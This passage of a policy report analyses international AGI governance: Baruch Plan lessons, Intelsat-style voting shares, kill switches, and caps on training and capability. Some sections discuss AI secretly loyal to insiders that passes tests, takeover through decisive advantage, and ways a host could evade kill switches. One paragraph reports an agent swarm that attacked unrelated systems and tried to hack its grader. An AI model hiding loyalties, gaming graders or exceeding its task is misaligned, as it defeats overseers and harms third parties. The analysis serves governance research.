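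Some of the technical assumptions held up poorly. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) notes that nobody had shown in practice that denaturing worked, and that prospectors had since found uranium in places where no one expected it in 1946. The consultants had wanted the Authority to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous activities, so it might have adapted, but its mining monopoly would have been harder to police than they thought.

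### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. After mining companies lobbied him, he weakened the proposal on ownership. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he asked for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, and for either ownership or managerial control of dangerous activities. He also demanded swift punishment for violations, with no veto for permanent members of the Security Council. Acheson, Lilienthal and their colleagues had all opposed adding sanctions because they thought a control system could warn of a violation but not guarantee security.

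Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making, possessing and using nuclear weapons. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, he wanted governments to consider enforcement only after the ban was in place. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate control system was working, and until then it would remain the only country that had them. Each side was therefore asking the other to take the larger risk first. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" before he was sure that others could not arm.

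Gromyko also objected to international ownership as interference in a country's internal affairs. Wu suggests that foreign staff could have revealed how weak the Soviet Union was after the war. Moscow could expect to lose most votes at the United Nations, so giving up its veto meant trusting a majority friendly to Washington. Baruch answered that states freely give up some sovereignty in every treaty. Wu notes that Baruch could have added that sovereign states can also withdraw. Baruch's speech set no terms for leaving, and he wanted penalties for anyone who ran a dangerous project without the Authority's licence.

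Perhaps no version of the plan would have succeeded. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union was working on its own bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American programme, had guessed that this would take 20 years, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. The talks ended that November.

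ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even for humanity's benefit. That was part of the reason, but the plan would also have required the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon that its main rival already had. Wu faults American planners for concentrating on whether the system would work and giving little thought to whether Moscow might accept it. A sole AI developer under American leadership would put China in a similar position, though China already has capable AI companies.

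Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that applies this history to AI, suggests that a monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments did set up a partial version in 1957, when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the proposed Authority. But partial measures did not prevent the nuclear arms race between the superpowers, which the consultants had been trying to stop.

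### Where the comparison with uranium fails

AI chips resemble uranium in that few places can supply them, which is useful, but they are less useful as a warning sign. Under the 1946 plan, any unauthorised mine would have been a violation, whereas a large data centre may just be running a service that answers customers' questions. An AI project would have as clear a "red light" only if it owned every large data centre or if governments banned private ones, and MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI propose neither.

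Other countries would also have less time to respond to a seizure. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need 12 months to produce a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. A government that seized a data centre holding a trained model could start using the model almost at once. If data centres were spread among several countries, the others would still have computers after a seizure, but they would not have a year's warning.

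The political circumstances were unusual too. Zaidi and Dafoe found in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But the diplomats of 1946 had already seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* warns that a future technology may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control it. The US government also owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to hand them over. To make a similar offer today, it would first have to take control of frontier AI from the companies that build it.

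## Who would control a single developer, and how it could be captured

Intelsat's members could launch their own satellites if they disliked how it was run, and eventually many did. A country that disliked how a sole AI developer behaved could not build its own model, buy an equally good one elsewhere, hire a rival company to look for hidden faults, or defend itself with AI of the same strength. It would have to rely on the developer's own rules and on whoever had the power to enforce them.

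Capture means that one state, company, faction or person gains control of an institution meant to serve many. The people who do this may have started with good intentions, but power can corrupt them, partly because they no longer depend on anyone who might object. An organisation that is about to become very powerful will also attract people who want power.

### How an AI project could become a world government

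Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it:

1. If people can make AGI behave as intended, somebody must decide what the intended behaviour is. By default this would be the project's governing board, which would then control its AGI and any later systems.
2. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion.
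3. A project with the only superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed.
4. From then on, the project would decide what happened to everyone else. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

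Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI would improve and whether other countries could respond in time. Forethought thinks a world government is more likely if progress is very fast, continues for a long time and does not depend on outside suppliers. A project that had to order each new batch of chips from abroad would still have to bargain with their makers.

Of private, national and international projects, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could see what it was doing and take it over by force. Other countries could threaten a national project with war, or withhold chipmaking equipment until they got access to the model weights. An international project would be harder to threaten, because its members could include the whole chip supply chain and fewer hostile countries would remain outside. So bringing in more governments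 makes a world government more likely, but less likely to be ruled by one person. Forethought accepts this trade-off because it considers avoiding autocracy extremely important.

Forethought recommends a coalition of democracies with an explicitly temporary constitution, because nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and people could probably do it better later, with AI to help them. Each country's voting power would be fixed in advance so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Votes would also be weighted, since under one vote per country, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed weights could become very unfair as populations changed. It makes these recommendations only insofar as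 a world government is a real possibility, and does not claim they are best overall.

### What 52 per cent of the votes would decide

Intelsat for AGI would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Votes would be proportional to equity. The calculations below use these shares but are not Forethought's.

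Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. The United States could pass them alone, and nothing could pass without it, because everyone else together would have 48 per cent. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. They include the choice of contractor, the release of a model, limits on whom the AI may be loyal to, and amendments to the treaty. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders together would have barely enough to supply them, bringing the total to 67 per cent.

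But companies can buy some of the 23 per cent, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and votes were counted only over the remaining 77 per cent, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, more than two-thirds. The American share could be even higher, because the draft treaty treats influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The 10 per cent set aside for countries in good standing might therefore carry no votes unless those countries joined.

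| Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone, without a founder-consent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | No |
| Founders and countries in good standing (77%) | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only (67%) | 77.6% | Yes |

Small changes could reverse the middle result. If countries bought just over one percentage point of the equity for sale, the American share would fall below two-thirds. If only founders' shares counted at the start, countries would have to buy more than 11 points. If negotiators defined the threshold as two-thirds of all equity, voting or not, 52 per cent would never be enough.

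MacAskill's founder-consent rule would solve the problem by also requiring six of the nine founding members to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision, no matter who bought the remaining shares. But the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits this rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. Under that draft, if companies bought all the shares for sale, the United States could amend the treaty alone and remove the limits on whom the AI may be loyal to.

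The omission looks like a drafting mistake, since MacAskill describes the rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. Restoring the rule would still leave many decisions to a simple majority, because the draft's list of major decisions does not mention budgets or the appointment of managers.

### If the host country seized the data centres

Voting rules work only while the country with the computers obeys them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) gives an example of the United States breaking its word to a close ally. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb worked, the United States cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense.

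A Senate-ratified treaty would be a stronger promise, but Congress could still override it with a later law. The other members would then have no remedy in American courts.

Forethought's plan therefore includes physical safeguards, although the draft treaty does not mention them. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model weights so that decrypting them required the agreement of six of the nine founders. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would hide the key in a polynomial, an equation for a curve, and give each founder one point on the curve. If the polynomial has degree five, any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five points reveal nothing about it.

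This would protect the weights well in storage, but running the model requires decrypting them. Unless the chips can keep the weights secret from whoever owns the building, a government that sent in soldiers after the founders had approved a model's use might find its weights unlocked.

The founders' leaders would also have access to kill switches for the data centres. If each could use them alone, any of nine governments could hold up the project, and so could a hacker who broke into one government's system. Bostrom describes a version that avoids this, in which each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the computers would stop if six or more countries withheld theirs. A host government could not keep the computers running by cutting the cable, because that would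 also cut off the messages. It would have to tamper with the equipment that checked them, or copy the weights beforehand to other computers, of which the United States has plenty.

Kill switches may also conflict with protection against theft. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, wants an American government project to cut its data centres off from outside networks, and notes that this would rule out a remote shutdown device. Foreign governments would need at least a narrow connection to trigger a shutdown, and spies could try to exploit it.

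MacAskill thinks the United States might plausibly refuse the switches. He offers a milder alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if others break the agreement. This would be a much weaker threat if the chips were divided like the founders' equity. The other eight founders would together own 22 per cent of the chips, and if they destroyed them all, the United States would still have the remaining 78 per cent.

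### Managers, staff and secret loyalties

People inside the project might also try to take it over. In the past, anyone planning a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace these people with AI systems that obey only that leader. A few insiders could use powerful AI that no one else can access to plan, hack or design weapons. Or developers could build AI that is secretly loyal to one person or group, so that it behaves normally in tests but works for them when it has the chance.

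Intelsat for AGI would be exposed to secret loyalties because a contractor would train the models. Even if governments agreed on rules for the AI's behaviour, a handful of engineers could train it to follow different ones. A commenter called damc4 raised this problem under *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, asking who would decide the AI's goal and how anyone would ensure that developers gave it that goal.

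The draft treaty addresses who decides by limiting what can go in the "model spec", the document that describes how the AI should behave. These limits should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. If the project published the spec, outsiders could compare the AI's behaviour with it and report differences. That would expose an obvious bias, but not a loyalty designed to stay hidden until a particular moment.

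Auditors would therefore have to examine the model and how it was trained. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes an internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one who oversaw American reconstruction spending in Afghanistan. The team could also review complaints from technical staff, who could stay anonymous by complaining through a representative. Technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A supermajority of a board of experts would have to approve each major step, including letting staff use a new model for research.

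These measures would make it harder for a manager to ignore a warning. But Hastings-Woodhouse designed them mainly to stop unsafe AI from being built, and her report largely leaves the concentration of power out of scope. She wants a plan for responding to an internal coup, and mentions emergency shutdowns or military intervention. In an international project, the nearest army would usually belong to the host country, so calling on it for help against the staff could end with the host seizing the project, which the kill switches were meant to prevent.

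The main technical defences against secret loyalties, including audits of data and models, also remain significantly underdeveloped, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). An international project could at least have several governments send their own auditors, so plotters would have to deceive or recruit all of them. But this would give more people access to the project's most sensitive secrets.

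### How a temporary arrangement could become permanent

Capture could also happen slowly, without a plot. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. A board that could not keep up would have to rely on summaries from managers, or from the project's own AI. It might let managers make urgent decisions without a vote, and during an intelligence explosion almost every decision could seem urgent. Bostrom expects that the faster events move, the more they will depend on the values and competence of whoever is in key positions. Hastings-Woodhouse would put a hard limit on how far AI may speed up the work. That would protect the board's role, but a project that feared a foreign rival would be tempted to raise it.

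The time limit on Intelsat for AGI is meant to prevent its first constitution from becoming permanent. But members could take up to five years after AGI to agree definitive terms, which is a long time if superintelligence arrives within months. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had achieved AGI, and therefore when the five years began. The draft's list of major decisions does not mention appointing this committee, so a simple majority might choose its members.

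The draft also does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old terms stayed in force, the country they favoured could keep them by refusing every alternative. A stricter rule would end the project's authority unless members voted to renew it. But an abrupt end would also be dangerous, because it could free everyone to start racing again. The treaty would therefore need to state who looked after the models and computers in the meantime.

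### Would members keep one another in check?

Forethought responds to many of these worries by arguing that members would demand checks and balances before joining, because each would fear domination by the others. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, and that the other leaders could oppose one who did.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* gives a simple model in which any given democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to conspire, the chance that all four would be willing is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

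Under the same assumption, the founder-consent rule in Intelsat for AGI makes a large difference. With the rule, the American leader and at least five of the other eight would have to be willing, and the chance of that is about 0.2 per cent. If the United States could act alone, the chance would be 20 per cent.

These figures are too optimistic about coalitions because they treat each leader as independent. Ebenezer Dukakis, another commenter, objects that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their compatriots. One political movement could therefore win power in several member countries at once. He would prefer institutions that can survive several simultaneous failures.

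Members would probably demand some protection against capture but might not get enough. The Netherlands and Japan would have more bargaining power than Intelsat's European members had, because they could refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. Yet Forethought expects the United States to accept the project partly because the country "still controls the vast majority of what happens". Stronger checks would make capture less likely but give the United States less reason to join.

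Members also have little reason to protect outsiders. Nine governments could share power fairly among themselves and still dominate everyone else. The coalition's internal checks would prevent one member's leader from becoming a dictator, but countries outside it would rely mainly on members' promises for protection.

### Would several developers be safer?

Several developers can check one another in ways that a single organisation cannot. One company's AI could look for hidden loyalties in another's. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model would not control all of them. Staff who distrusted their employer could leave for a competitor, and the public could compare the companies' products.

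Bostrom's open global investment model is meant to spread control without a new international organisation. One or more companies would build AGI under government regulation and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies, and rich and powerful shareholders in many countries would have a personal interest in holding it to that promise. Bostrom also relies on the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, including foreign-owned property. This is stronger legal protection than a treaty offers, but compensation would not give shareholders back their control over the AI.

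Bostrom argues that ownership through shares would be less unequal than an American national project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, if everyone owns the same amount, to 1, if one person owns everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for shares worldwide and about 0.96 for a project that all Americans controlled equally. Both figures are extremely high, and owning shares is different from controlling a company. In his example, if 1 per cent of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1 per cent would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that ideally both profits and votes would be widely distributed, but founders who wanted to keep control would have reason to resist that.

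Power could still become concentrated even with several companies. Three or four developers could collude or merge much more easily than thirty, and one could pull far ahead during an intelligence explosion. If they were all in the same country, as the leading ones now are, they would also offer limited protection against its government. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, an American law on supplies for national defence, might let the President direct scarce computing power to one project and so stop the others, though experts dispute this.

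Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* gives a very uncertain best guess that centralising would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Several developers would provide the strongest check on power if they were about equally capable and based in different countries. But they would also have the most reason to race under those conditions, unless something else restrained them.

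## Caps on training and capability shared by several developers

A shared cap would hold rival developers to the same limit, giving them less reason to race, and governments could impose one without founding a laboratory. Its effect would depend on what it limits and how high it is. The caps under discussion in December 2026 range from a draft treaty's proposed ban on training another model on the scale of GPT-4 to a two-week wait that one company has imposed on itself.

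### What a cap can limit

The simplest cap limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. A developer can estimate the total beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and inspectors can compare the estimate with records from the chips. The cap has to specify how operations are counted, because chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and a developer might argue that each operation on them should count as half an operation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, prevents this by counting either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It also sets a stricter limit on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and applies that limit to all further training of models older than the treaty. Otherwise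 a developer could keep improving a model that was already above the cap.

A cap on chips limits how much computing power a developer may hold, or hold without supervision. Inspectors would count chips in H100-equivalents, using sales records and site visits. A developer could evade the cap by scattering chips among small sites and linking them over a network, or by repeatedly moving them ahead of the inspectors. The same draft treaty therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a task, and it bans rotating them among sites.

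Neither count measures what a model can do, so some proposals would cap capability itself, as measured by exams, hacking exercises or a statistical score. The developer or an outside tester could run the tests. As training becomes more efficient, a capability cap still limits the same abilities, while a FLOP cap allows more capable models. But a developer may learn how capable a model is only after training it, and can focus on improving abilities the chosen test doesn't measure.

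Other caps would limit how fast AI improves AI. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, discuss three. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. A deployment lag requires the company's researchers to use models that are a set number of months old. A freeze bars models above a set level of capability from helping with AI research. They slightly prefer the compute cap, which would slow research at once, but would ideally combine it with a lag or freeze for the longer term.

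Enforcing any of these caps requires knowing what a company's chips are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies report how they use their computing and that an independent auditor verify the reports. In their example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of a company's computing before the cap and 19 per cent after it, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. A company could cheat by labelling capabilities research as safety research, or by running it on chips the auditor does not know about. In the full version of the paper, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

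Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that hidden chips would also defeat a deployment lag. He wants audited reports on how developers use their computing power before almost any other limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a first set of such figures for one company, along with how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents.

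### MIRI's draft agreement

The strictest cap worked out in detail comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people knew how to build it safely.

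The times in the last column assume the same chip speed as before, 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Threshold | Rule above it | Time 16 H100s would need to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report the run, get approval and accept monitoring | 18 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training of any kind | 5 years |

The limit on chips is also sixteen H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Any larger cluster would have to move into a monitored facility. A group that stayed just under the limit would need five years to break the ban on training, so the chip limit makes the ban much harder to break secretly.

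A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code and an estimate of the run's size, and let inspectors see its data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. A new organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would then monitor the run and could pause it. It could also permit some specialised runs, such as those in medicine.

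An Executive Council would supervise the technical body. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide unanimously. The council would appoint the body's director-general, set its budget and approve inspections at short notice, and either member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

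Under this rule, neither country could raise the cap without the other's agreement. Both would also have to agree to lower it, even as algorithms improved. Read literally, MIRI's summary would let a country block an inspection of its own sites, although both countries would also watch each other with their own intelligence services. *A Tentative Draft* has no such vetoes. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and settles most questions by simple majority. The other members could outvote the United States or China on those questions, so both countries would probably prefer MIRI's version.

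Scher and colleagues call their proposal a halt, and it would nearly be one. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, used about four and five times as much training compute as the cap would allow, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as much. OpenAI's fleet of late 2025 could have reached the cap of 10^24 operations in 24 minutes. The agreement would also restrict or ban research into more efficient AI chips and much better ways to train general-purpose models, so that developers could not use such advances to make up for smaller training runs. They could keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead and that everyone would miss out on some benefits of better AI.

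A high cap would barely affect competition. If governments set it at 10^28 FLOP and the largest training runs grew fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, no developer would reach the limit for nearly two years. A developer whose best model had taken 10^26 FLOP could still train one with a hundred times as much compute. The same treaty text could therefore produce a halt or an ordinary race, depending on where the cap was set.

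### Amodei's plan for a slower race

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, the chief executive of Anthropic proposes something between the two (Amodei, 2026). He asks companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, but not to stop training. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

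Amodei's other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other companies, including Anthropic, had less severe incidents.

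The plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some coordination between competitors is legally difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical capability levels.

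Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns part of this into an outline for American legislation. It has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
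4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. Companies pace the frontier, so that safety and security improve along with capability.

The fourth principle contains the clearest cap. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The word "significantly" would cause trouble, because a company could make a series of small improvements and argue that none was large enough to trigger the wait.

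Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future AI more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days, comparing the company to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If AI needs six more generations to reach the most dangerous level, as he assumes for argument's sake, the waits would total 84 days.

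### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which hurt it competitively. Its statement does not name an outside body to check the limits, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses them as a fancy way of having no limits.

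The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. At each point in a test document, the model gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next fragment, averaged over the document, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right fragment a probability of about 37 per cent. By the time models began solving open problems in mathematics, the loss was about 0.76 and the probability about 47 per cent.

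Perplexity has one clear advantage over FLOP. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing, the FLOP count halves but the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an evaluator from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, making much the same point.

Kaplan welcomed the idea on 4 December and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he thinks the measure has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a general capability index because o1 had much more reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the companies' scores may not be comparable. Kaplan worries most that companies under a perplexity cap would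 put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he says may be more dangerous.

A company could also make its score look worse on purpose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the absurd example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity no matter how capable it was.

Ivanov also estimated how much progress a perplexity cap would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. So even if the cap worked perfectly, about half of the progress would continue. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies, and if they responded as Kaplan expects, more than half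 would continue. However, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using loss together with other measurements. Those measurements would have to catch much of the progress that a loss cap misses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not agreed on what they should be.

### How much time these limits would buy

The AI Futures Project has a model of how quickly AI would advance as it took over AI research. Lifland (2026) uses it in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate the effect of Anthropic's measures. Gould and Bostock (2026) use it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long such a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

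| Limit | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
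| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Anthropic's six-week delay has so little effect because its other research continues. Researchers can keep testing better methods during the delay and use them when the training run starts. Lifland thinks his median estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

A waiting period slows progress more because it applies to every new model and the delays add up. But it doesn't stop research either, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume conditions that favor it, with the wait starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement.

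These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's estimates and Gould and Bostock's come from the same model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Still, the waiting periods would have to be several times more effective than the model suggests to provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Larsen and Dean's compute cap would provide about a year, and they think even that would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to agree on something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

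### Does an equal cap favour the leader?

A fixed cap favours developers that are behind, because the leader has to stop when it reaches the cap and the others can catch up. If two developers have 900,000 and 100,000 chips and each may use only 50,000 for research, the larger one loses its whole advantage. A percentage cap preserves the leader's advantage: at 15 per cent, the same developers could use 135,000 and 15,000 chips, so the larger one would still have nine times as many.

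The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to Parrack (2026) in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*. He argues that America's real advantage is its lead of several years in computing, since its lead in research is only a few months. The United States could therefore slow its research without losing its lead, if it kept building data centres and putting AI to use. This argument is less convincing if an intelligence explosion is near, because a few months' lead in research could then matter far more.

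A waiting period would leave the gap between two developers unchanged if both observed it. If only American companies did, a 90-day wait could use up most of their lead, at least as measured by publicly available models. But Chinese companies would also slow down to some extent. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Even so, Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so he expects the United States to need an agreement with China.

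### What developers would still compete on

Under MIRI's agreement, companies could compete on the price and reliability of their existing models, on products built with them and on specialised systems. Under a perplexity cap, they would compete on reinforcement learning and on getting better answers by letting models compute for longer. Customers might notice little difference, but competition under a perplexity cap would still produce more capable AI.

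A percentage cap would still give companies a strong reason to buy chips. A company that doubled its computing would double the research it was allowed to do, and revenue from the computing it moved from research to customers would help pay for the new chips. Governments could prevent this by capping the total computing a company uses for research, but a fixed total would favour whoever is behind, and the United States would be less likely to accept it.

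Another problem with limits that rise in stages is that each company would collect chips and prepare its methods in advance, so that it could start a larger run on the day the limit rose. It would also have a commercial reason to argue that its safeguards were already good enough. OpenAI's proposal would be especially vulnerable to this if the companies decided for themselves when they had met the conditions.

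## International licensing of several developers

Under a licensing regime, a regulator, rather than the company itself, decides whether a company has met the conditions for building a more capable system.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which national regulators would license companies, and an international body would certify the countries whose regulators did the job properly. Belfield's proposal, whose later stages include the partnership between the United States and its allies, adds a stronger incentive by barring countries without a certified system from importing the most advanced AI chips.

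### From application to suspension

Trager and colleagues would have governments license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres that do the computing. Belfield describes similar national rules that would grow stricter in stages. Together, the two proposals give a procedure with six steps:

1. Before training starts, the company applies for a permit and describes its method, its data and the hardware it will use.
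2. It submits evidence that the run is acceptably safe, in a "safety case" like those for nuclear power stations, and shows how it will stop thieves from copying the weights.
3. Outside assessors check this evidence. They also test the model, ideally during training as well as afterwards.
4. The regulator grants the permit, refuses it or attaches conditions, which could include a cap on the size of the run. The company needs further approval to release the model.
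5. During training, the data centre reports how customers use its chips. Auditors can also send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with a run that nobody declared.
6. If the company breaks the conditions, the regulator can halt the run or suspend the licence. Data centres may not supply computing power to an unlicensed company.

Regulators already require this kind of advance permission for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

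How much of this mattered would depend on the thresholds. Trager and colleagues suggest, as examples, licensing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 900 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 32 days. A company could therefore train a model that required a licence in a data centre too small to need one, without anyone there having to report it.

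Belfield sets the licensing threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, a figure several governments had adopted by 2024 as a threshold for extra scrutiny, and expects it to rise so that it covers only a few systems. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they would not have needed a licence. To cover them, regulators would have to lower the threshold, and many more companies would then need licences.

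### Certificates for countries

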